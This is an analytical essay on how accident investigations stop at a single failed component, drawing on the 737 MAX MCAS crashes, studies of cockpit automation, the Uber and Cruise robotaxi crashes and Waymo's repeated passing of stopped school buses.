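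The Ethiopian bureau's single probable cause, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor input, together with an "unrecoverable activation system". The bureau listed contributing factors separately. "Unrecoverable" is too strong for MCAS in general, since the crew flying to Jakarta did recover.

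The NTSB and the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, both objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's part. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA complained that the pilots did not apply the checklists, tried to use the autopilot against procedure, left the thrust too high and made too little use of the electric trim. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that the BEA thought excessive speed and insufficient trim had together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable.

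If the inquiry ended there, it would shift the blame from a broken sensor to a defective crew. But the BEA also criticised the Ethiopian report for not analysing why the pilots behaved as they did, given their training, their experience and the way the airline passed on knowledge. For example, the BEA noted that the airline had sent information about MCAS only through an electronic document system, which could not check whether crews had understood it. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, also said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored why the crew failed to take meaningful action.

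Better training would have helped, but probably less than its advocates hope. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200, so inexperience does not explain that accident. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207, yet he suggested the right switches within 40 seconds of the first activation. The crew that saved its aircraft had an extra pilot with no flying duties, which airlines do not normally provide. Even with better training, the software could still create the same emergency whenever a sensor failed.

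#### Boeing and the regulator

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave the broadest account of the causes. Its staff reviewed about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. They concluded that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake, or mismanaged event", and blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists production pressure among the committee's main themes.

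The committee's account connects commercial pressure to particular decisions, which explains more than the pressure alone, since every manufacturer is under it. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. A prominent new flight-control system would have made the requirement harder to avoid, so Boeing planned to play MCAS down. It also rejected an indicator light for the system. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

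The committee treats two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. No set of rules can guarantee safety, so the crashes alone show only that compliance was not enough here. The record of who decided what supports the committee's stronger conclusion. The committee's Democratic majority staff, who had an interest in the politics of regulation, wrote the report, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own documents.

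The repair at this level is stricter certification, with more independent engineers and fuller disclosure to pilots. That could prevent accidents in aircraft not yet designed, but it would not change the software in the MAX aircraft already flying, so MCAS still had to be fixed.

### The right action in the wrong world

Dekker and Woods begin with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines. Such a machine acts on a model of the world, which may be no more than a few measurements and rules. It cannot detect whether the model matches the world, so an action that fits the model can be disastrous in reality. Lowering the nose, as MCAS did, would have been correct if the wing had really been at 74.5 degrees to the air, but the aircraft was in a normal climb, and then in a dive.

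They describe this kind of automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct. MCAS was strong because it could repeatedly move a large control surface without a pilot's approval. It was silent because, although the cockpit was full of alarms, nothing told the crew that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, or why. It was difficult to direct because the pilots could not switch off MCAS and keep their own electric trim. They were not strong enough to recover with the power off, but turning it back on also reactivated MCAS.

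According to Dekker and Woods, many people claimed after the accidents that "the automation" had not failed. The claim is defensible only if "the automation" means the control software alone, without the sensors, the alerts and the means for pilots to intervene. Dekker and Woods say this confusion is also common about autonomous systems and AI, and argue that it makes people overestimate reliability and underestimate how much support human supervisors need.

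The claim is doubtful even within the narrow boundary. MCAS followed its detailed logic, but the House committee found that it did not meet its design requirements, including a more general requirement not to interfere with recovery from a dive.

The boundary also affected what Boeing tested. In 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could trip MCAS, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. MCAS was not part of the MAX's safety case, the formal argument that the aircraft was safe, so extra reliability in its input seemed unnecessary. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the Lion Air crash, but the FAA did not.

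Dekker and Woods also criticise people who treat each such accident as a basic design error with a standard engineering fix. Woods and Nadine Sarter had raised the same issue two decades earlier in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, where they asked whether problems with cockpit automation were minor glitches to patch or signs of a deeper problem.

### The case for a second sensor

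The standard fix has more merit than Dekker and Woods allow. The right-hand sensor was working on both accident flights. Comparing it with the left-hand sensor would have revealed a disagreement of up to 59 degrees on flight 302, and MCAS could then have switched itself off. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, which matters only in unusual manoeuvres. The pilots would still have had a shaking column and unreliable instruments, but the stabiliser would not have kept pushing the nose down.

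The gain in safety is also large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one sensor will misfire at that rate, while software that requires both to agree will misfire on only one flight in 10 billion if the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because ice, a flock of birds or a maintenance error could affect both sensors. If one in a hundred false high readings is accompanied by a false high reading from the other sensor, the software will misfire on about one flight in 10 million. This rate is a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent, but still a hundred times lower than with one sensor.

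The single input does well on the tests for a good component explanation. Two of the three flights described here on which MCAS received a false reading ended in a crash, so the flaw was far more dangerous than a worn part that does no harm on most trips. Removing it would have prevented both accidents, although the sensors had failed for different reasons and the crews had responded differently. The single input was therefore a main cause of both, whatever else contributed.

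Dekker and Woods make a stronger case about the next accident. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737, of an older type without MCAS, approached Amsterdam with a faulty left radio altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground. The aircraft had a second altimeter that worked, but the autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the faulty one and cut the power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. The aircraft stalled and nine people died. An inquiry that classified this as an altimeter problem would have given nobody a reason to look at angle-of-attack sensors when Boeing designed MCAS.

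The standard fix could be extended into a general rule that no automated system may control the flight path based on one sensor. That rule would have covered both the altimeter and MCAS, but not Qantas flight 72, one of five accidents in a Volpe Center study for the FAA on crew responses to system failures. The Airbus had three units supplying angle-of-attack data. In 2008, one of them produced brief spikes of false data, and because of a flaw in how the flight computers filtered them, the aircraft twice pitched down, injuring more than a hundred people.

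The repair that the FAA accepted in November 2020 did more than add a second sensor input. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. The second sensor makes a false activation unlikely, and the other changes limit the harm if one happens. Dekker and Woods want engineers to plan for that possibility from the start by treating misbehaviour of powerful automation as a top-level hazard in risk analysis and testing. They cite accidents in several industries to show that the hazard is general, but do not estimate how often it occurs.

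### Following the automation through an accident

To find out whether the MAX accidents fit a wider pattern, researchers need to compare cases consistently. Rayo and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises their method as "automation centered process tracing". Process tracing means reconstructing an event moment by moment to see how the people involved understood it and what they did. In the automation-centred version, analysts trace the machines in the same detail. They look for mismatches between the actual situation, the automation's model of it and the crew's understanding of both, and examine how each arose and whether anyone resolved it.

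Flight 302 shows what this can add. The story above is mostly about MCAS, but the Ethiopian bureau's data show that the left sensor misled several other systems, most of them before MCAS activated:

| Time | Actual flight | What the automation did | What the crew saw or felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 05:38:44 | Normal climb after lift-off | Gave a stall warning, and calculated the left-hand speed and altitude too low | The captain's column shook, and the two pilots' displays disagreed |
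| 05:39:23 to 05:39:56 | Climb, then a descent | Calculated a minimum speed above the actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate | The autopilot engaged at the third attempt and disconnected after 32 seconds |
| 05:39:56 to 05:40:38 | Speed rising, engines near take-off power | Stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, because the left and right airspeeds differed | The display kept showing "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", with no alert |
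| Same period | Speed approaching the 340-knot limit | Calculated a minimum speed higher than the maximum the aircraft may fly | A warning band covered the captain's whole speed scale |

The BEA was right that the captain did not reduce thrust, which he could have done by hand, but this only partly explains the excessive speed. The autothrottle had also stopped receiving valid commands, and the only sign of this was a label that did not change. The autopilot had already begun to lower the nose because of the same false reading. Giving MCAS alone a second sensor would have removed the most dangerous effect but left all the effects in the table.

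The eighteen cases led Rayo and colleagues to six findings:

1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew and with each other. They can overrule pilots who are trying to fix a problem, hide another system's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in a state from which recovery is harder.
2. Automatic protections against failure can themselves fail. If they miss a problem, they delay the crew's diagnosis, and if they raise a false alarm, they can prompt the wrong action.
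3. Connections between automated systems can spread a failure that would otherwise have stayed in one place. They can also turn what designers intended as a backup into a single point of failure.
4. More complex automation can be harder to diagnose, because the cues are ambiguous or too many alerts arrive together.
5. Crews can struggle to keep the automation set up correctly as events move on. They may not know which system controls what, may not notice a change, and may take over late and abruptly.
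6. Time limits what crews can do. Automation can misbehave in the busiest part of a flight, and its misbehaviour can make events move faster still.

Flight 302 fits nearly all of the findings. As the table shows, one reading reached the displays, the autopilot, the autothrottle and the stall warning, which illustrates the connections described in the third finding.

The findings come with seven broader themes. Three are about how trouble spreads. Adding powerful automation creates more interdependence, bad sensor data or faulty logic produces behaviour that crews struggle to understand, and interdependence increases the damage such errors can do. Two are about the crew, who play a central part in resolving problems by reconfiguring the automation when it misbehaves, so managing its configuration is a core part of their job. The other two are that new technology blurs older engineering distinctions,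 and that people need to see new kinds of information when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation.

Eighteen chosen cases can support these findings about what can happen, but they cannot show how often automation interferes with crews, or whether it does so more often than it helps. The study's title mentions both help and hindrance, but all six findings describe hindrance. Flights on which automation quietly prevented an accident rarely lead to an investigation, so a collection of incidents will tend to leave them out. In contrast, the theme about crews agrees with the audits of ordinary flights, in which pilots routinely dealt with malfunctions.

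### Automation failures and interface failures

Randall Mumaw, who studies how pilots use automation, argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface tells the crew, both when the automation has broken down and when it is performing as designed. Pilots need to know the automation's state, goal and limits, and whether it is approaching one of those limits. They also need to know whether its data are valid, whether its actions are reasonable in the circumstances, and how to intervene.

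This avoids the dispute over whether MCAS "failed", since a pilot needs the same information either way. It also identifies gaps that a search for malfunctions could miss. For example, a simple reasonableness check would have caught a minimum speed above the maximum speed without having to identify the faulty sensor.

There is a risk of treating the interface as the next component to blame. Better displays, including an MCAS light, would not have made the trim wheel easier to turn or removed the software's ability to keep lowering the nose. A light that came on with MCAS would probably have helped the Lion Air crew, who had never heard of the system, more than the Ethiopian crew, who found the right switches in less than 40 seconds. An earlier warning might have helped the Ethiopian crew more than the light. The left sensor went wrong 76 seconds before MCAS first activated. If the displays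 had marked its data as invalid then, the pilots might have left the flaps down, which would have prevented MCAS from activating.

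## Robotaxi investigations: the software, the driver and the remote assistant

A robotaxi has no crew on board, but people still test it, respond to its requests for help and decide where and when it may drive. When a robotaxi does something dangerous, an investigator can blame the software, a person or the company. After Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, the cause given in published explanations changed from the software to a remote assistant within three months, while the cars kept passing buses.

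### Human error as a component finding

An inquiry that ends with "human error" has only identified a component that failed, just like one that ends with "the sensor was bad", and hasn't explained why the same error did no harm on other days.

Unlike a worn sensor, a person can be punished as well as replaced. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems over which they have little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of the paper's examples is Three Mile Island, where official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes.

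Elish argues that these operators receive more blame than their control over events justifies, though she does not claim that they did nothing wrong. The component-substitution fallacy is different because it is a mistake about explanation. An investigator can commit it without blaming anyone, by treating the operator's slip as the whole explanation.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she had repeatedly looked down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

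The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent unnecessary emergency stops.

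Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter, and its system avoided the collision in 17. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and its supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos that would have revealed phone use.

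Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB also gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part, because she had a brake pedal and would probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But people are bad at spending hours monitoring a machine that seldom requires them to intervene, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone. Convicting her did not fix the one-second delay or the disabled automatic braking, which Uber changed separately. Uber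 also put a second person back in the car.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

In January 2024, Cruise published two reports it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. Employees had played them a video of the accident but had not told them about the dragging, and a poor connection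 may have kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct how their software responded to collisions. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, noted that neither report was meant to make safety recommendations, and he offered his own in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He argued that a careful driver who saw a pedestrian struck in the next lane would have reacted before she landed in front of the car. He also argued that after a collision, a car that has lost track of a pedestrian should not move until somebody has checked where she is.

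Better classification of impacts would have prevented this dragging. Koopman's rule would also prevent a dragging caused by a different misclassification, because the car would stay where it was even if it misunderstood the collision. The rule's drawback is that stationary robotaxis can get in the way of emergency vehicles, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

### The school buses and the first repair

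Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The Austin school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025.

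On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car coming out of a side street stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, responded by opening an evaluation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

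Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter, including one in which a student was still in the road (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November, Topka asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

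Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the fault as follows:

1. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
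3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This is a better explanation than "a software bug", because making way for buses is sensible and the feature had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed the predictions. The repair was also well chosen. Waymo changed the priorities so that its cars would no longer put making way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus. That should work even when a car wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus.

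But the explanation covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped. Waymo's own figures support them. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, and Austin mails the car's owner a citation for each violation. Even if all 12 came from Austin, Waymo had not linked the fault to the other seven of the 19 violations.

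### Whether the repair worked

Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November. Some or all of the five violations after Waymo's letter may therefore have involved cars with the old software, so they do not show that the repair failed. The district still had good reason to complain if Waymo had told it that the updates were already in place.

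The December recall was a formal record of the November software update, which every recalled car had received by 17 November, and it added no further repair. The two were the same fix, though Koopman counts them as two failed fixes. In early December Waymo took two cars to a car park where the district had provided seven buses of different makes, and they ran tests for four hours. School Transportation News reports another software update a couple of weeks later.

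By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in November. The period from 17 November to 14 January is a little over eight weeks, or about five after allowing three for school holidays. At the earlier rate of about 1.5 a week, the district would have recorded about eight violations. If the repair had changed nothing, there would still be about a one in five chance of recording five or fewer. The winter figures therefore fit a repair that helped somewhat or did nothing, but not one that solved the problem.

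Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the incident to an existing investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The incidents may not have become more frequent, however, because the period after the update is about a year and the faulty release was in wide use for only two months before it.

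Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the old rate, it would have received about 30 citations in the roughly 20 weeks that Austin's schools were open between then and the query, so something had probably improved a great deal. Waymo's statement does not show whether the November update, a later change or fewer encounters with buses was responsible, and it covers only violations that somebody recorded and cited.

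### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Human drivers commit most of the violations in Austin, more than 7,000 by the district's count. Critics therefore compare rates per vehicle. Koopman estimates that Waymo had 24 violations among about 200 cars, or 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. School Transportation News gives one in four for Waymo and one in 263 for ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate about 65 times as high. These estimates are rough, as the gap between them shows.

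Both ratios also leave out how much each car drives. By Waymo's figures for February 2026, its 3,000 cars cover more than four million miles a week, or over 1,300 each. If an ordinary car covers about 220 miles a week, a Waymo has about six times as many chances to meet a bus. Dividing by six reduces Koopman's ratio from 12 to about 2, and the other from 65 to about 11. Waymo still did worse than human drivers on these figures, but a better comparison would use the number of stopped buses each group met instead of miles.

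Waymo has published little about how often its cars encounter school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely navigated "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and that he was confident they did better than people, according to Education Week (2026). Nobody outside the company can check that comparison without a more exact count that separates stopped buses from moving ones.

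The district's police made a different argument, about learning. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive another ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning", as an officer named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). The 98% figure is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. If one driver in a hundred gets a ticket each semester purely by chance, about 99% of ticketed drivers will avoid a second one even if they learned nothing from the first. Pickford's complaint about Waymo is stronger. A fleet ought to learn faster than people do, because one software update can change every car, whereas a ticket can teach only the driver who receives it.

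### The remote assistant's "No"

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
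2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB called this account preliminary and said that all aspects of the incident remained under investigation while it determined the probable cause. Two days after the account was published, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran it under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the article itself said the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

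Even a careful summary can present a sequence of events as cause and effect. Shepardson wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles had prompted the car to send its question, but the NTSB reported only that the car sent it after the first three vehicles had passed.

The wrong answer was very probably a but-for cause, since the car stayed still until the answer arrived. But calling it "human error" doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No", or why one word was enough to set the car moving. An investigator would want to know which images the assistant saw and for how long. Flashing lights can look dark in a still picture, and traffic moving past the bus may have suggested that it was not loading. The prompt also combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals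 were off.

The car's part in the decision deserves as much attention. It had stopped before anyone advised it to, so its software had presumably detected a reason to stop. A single answer from the remote assistant then outweighed that reason, much as a single sensor's reading was enough to activate MCAS on the 737 MAX. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says its assistants provide advice but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". If so, the software has to judge whether the advice is safe. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office concluded that this incident casts doubt on the claim.

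The assistant's position resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Waymo stresses how little control its assistants have, yet the headline attributed the whole violation to one of them. Waymo requires assistants to hold a driving licence and pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks make each assistant more reliable, but they don't change how the question is worded or what the car does with the answer. If Waymo retrained this assistant and changed nothing else, another wrong "No" could have the same result.

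NHTSA had taken a wider view before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it defined the system under investigation to include anything on or off the vehicle that contributed to the automated driving. It asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company designed the assistants' interface. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered.

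### Controlling the hazard before finding the fault

By the spring of 2026, there were at least three candidates for the weak component: the conflict between features described in the recall report, the cars' ability to recognise different buses and lights (which Waymo had tested in the car park), and the remote assistant. All three may have contributed, and it was reasonable to fix each one. The hazard throughout was a car driving past a bus while children were crossing.

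The district's demand addressed that hazard directly, because Waymo's cars could not pass a school bus if they were off the streets when the buses ran, whatever was wrong with the cars. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, avoiding scheduled stops, using the district's bus-tracking app, or putting safety drivers back in the cars. None of these requires finding the defect first, although the first would fail if a car did not recognise the bus at all.

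They do have drawbacks. The district's hours came to more than eight a day, including both rush hours, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Waymo also believed it had already solved the problem. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said in December that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That may have been a reasonable estimate at the time, but five more violations by mid-January gave Waymo a strong reason to reconsider.

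Koopman's first discussion question in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* is how a company should decide whether to stop operating when its cars are known to be breaking a traffic law. He also asks how outsiders can know that a repair has worked, and why Waymo's testing did not catch the problem. He expected the NTSB investigation to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing its conclusions. The NTSB can address recommendations to a manufacturer, an operator and a regulator after the same incident, so it doesn't have to single out one component as the weak one.

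### What fleet crash rates can answer

Waymo's defenders can reply that machines improve when each part is repaired as it fails. A software repair reaches every car, while human drivers must each be taught separately. If the fleet crashes less often than people do, its history of component repairs may count as a success.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

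Waymo's own analysis covers more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any injury (Waymo, 2026). Waymo has an interest in the result, but the independent study found a difference in the same direction. The period includes the months when Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses, so its overall record was strong despite those violations.

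These rates are good evidence for letting Waymo's cars operate, and they weaken any claim that the school-bus problem proves the cars unsafe in general. But they don't establish that repairing one part at a time produced the safety record. Much of that record may come from the original design, the absence of drunk or tired drivers, or system-wide decisions such as where Waymo offers the service.

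They also provide almost no evidence about safety around school buses. A car that illegally passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the comparison but no crash, so the violation slightly improves Waymo's rate. Waymo points out that none of the violations led to a collision, and that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing. But there were only 30 recorded violations, 24 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Even if one pass in ten led to a collision, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30. The true risk is probably far lower, but 30 passes are too few to show that. The relevant rate is the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, before and after each repair. NHTSA has requested the encounter counts needed to calculate it.

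## Why investigations stop at a component

The conclusion of the argument against component substitution is that an inquiry that stops at a component misses any causes elsewhere. This is nearly true by definition, since investigators cannot find a cause in a place they never examine. The conclusion matters only if inquiries do stop at components, and the remedy depends on why they do.

Every investigation has to stop somewhere, because each answer to "why?" can be followed by another "why?". *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) summarises three stopping rules that Rasmussen described investigators following in practice. They stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they can cure. The delivery robot's worn wheel sensor is both familiar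 and curable, so the engineers could stop there under either of the last two rules without asking whether the explanation was complete.

Cedergren and Petersen also classified 1,576 statements about causes in 35 railway accident reports, which the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. Depending on the country, 68% to 78% of the statements concerned equipment, physical processes or front-line staff. Another 19% to 27% concerned the company and its management, and only 3% to 5% concerned regulators, government or relations between organisations. These figures are rough, because a broken wheel may take ten sentences to describe and a badly written rule only one. They show what the boards focused on, which may not be where most of the causes were.

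### What investigators expect to find

An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) describes the main ones. In the domino model of the 1940s, one event sets off the next, and an investigator works back through the sequence. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, an accident happens when long-standing weaknesses in several layers of defence combine with an immediate error. In newer models, accidents result from interactions and feedback across the whole system.

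In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals. They found that all eight used "complex linear models", in which many conditions can combine but influence still runs in one direction, towards the accident. The manuals generally included people, technology, organisation and information among the factors to consider, but the causes investigators identified typically became a list of specific problems to fix.

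A manual can therefore have a wide scope and still lead to findings about individual components. When staff ignore alarms and engineers respond by adding more, an investigator using a linear model can record "assistant ignored warning" and "too many warnings" as separate problems, but cannot record that each makes the other worse. Investigators may not notice this limit because accident models are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised", according to an article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

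*One event three investigation*, a study of healthcare inquiries, goes further and starts from the position that investigators choose causes rather than find them. This is partly right, because the robot company's engineers chose which of several genuine causes to write down, but they did not choose how worn the sensor was.

The model may not be the main obstacle. In the Scandinavian study, two boards used formal methods of investigation and the third used none, yet their findings were spread across the levels in much the same way. Cedergren and Petersen put more weight on the investigators' experience. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, most investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, and no board routinely brought in a human factors specialist. The evidence for this part of the study is thinner, as it comes from interviews with two people from each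 board. The formal methods may also have shared the same linear assumptions, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about methods without those assumptions.

England's National Health Service has replaced root cause analysis with systems-based investigation, which allows a closer test. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. On a scale from 0 to 2 for taking a systems approach, the average rose from 1.14 to 2. But the recommendations hardly changed. Administrative measures, such as training, reminders and revised policies, made up 82% of them under root cause analysis and 89% under the new approach.

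Fourteen reports are too few to establish that the new approach produces worse recommendations. The new reports also covered only homicides and non-accidental deaths, while the old ones were more varied. Still, the result suggests that investigators who have learned to describe a system may not be able to recommend effective changes to it.

### Causes that come with a repair

Lundberg and colleagues found one reason for this when they interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could offer a practical remedy. In these cases the available repairs determined which causes the investigators reported, when it should have been the other way round. Most of the pressures they described came from their organisations rather than from flawed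 thinking.

Stopping at a repair is often sensible. The robot company cannot prevent wet leaves, and a long analysis of why they were there would help nobody. But what counts as practical depends on who is investigating. An engineer who has no power to restore monthly inspections will tend to find causes in sensors.

Hospitals have the best records of the remedies that investigators choose. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses that a large US teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 included a proposed solution. The hospital had a category called "standard of care met, no action needed", under which an inquiry was finished once investigators found that all staff had met the standard. An accident that arose from interactions between people who all met the standard could easily be put in this category.

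When the teams proposed solutions, the most common were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). The paper gives the total as 731 solutions in one place and 499 in another, so these percentages are approximate. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective, that human error was a factor, and that managers should re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings.

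Cases of surgical items left in patients recurred throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed each one. Kellogg and colleagues plausibly blame the quality of the solutions, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and without a rate or a comparison hospital, nobody can tell how many cases better solutions would have prevented.

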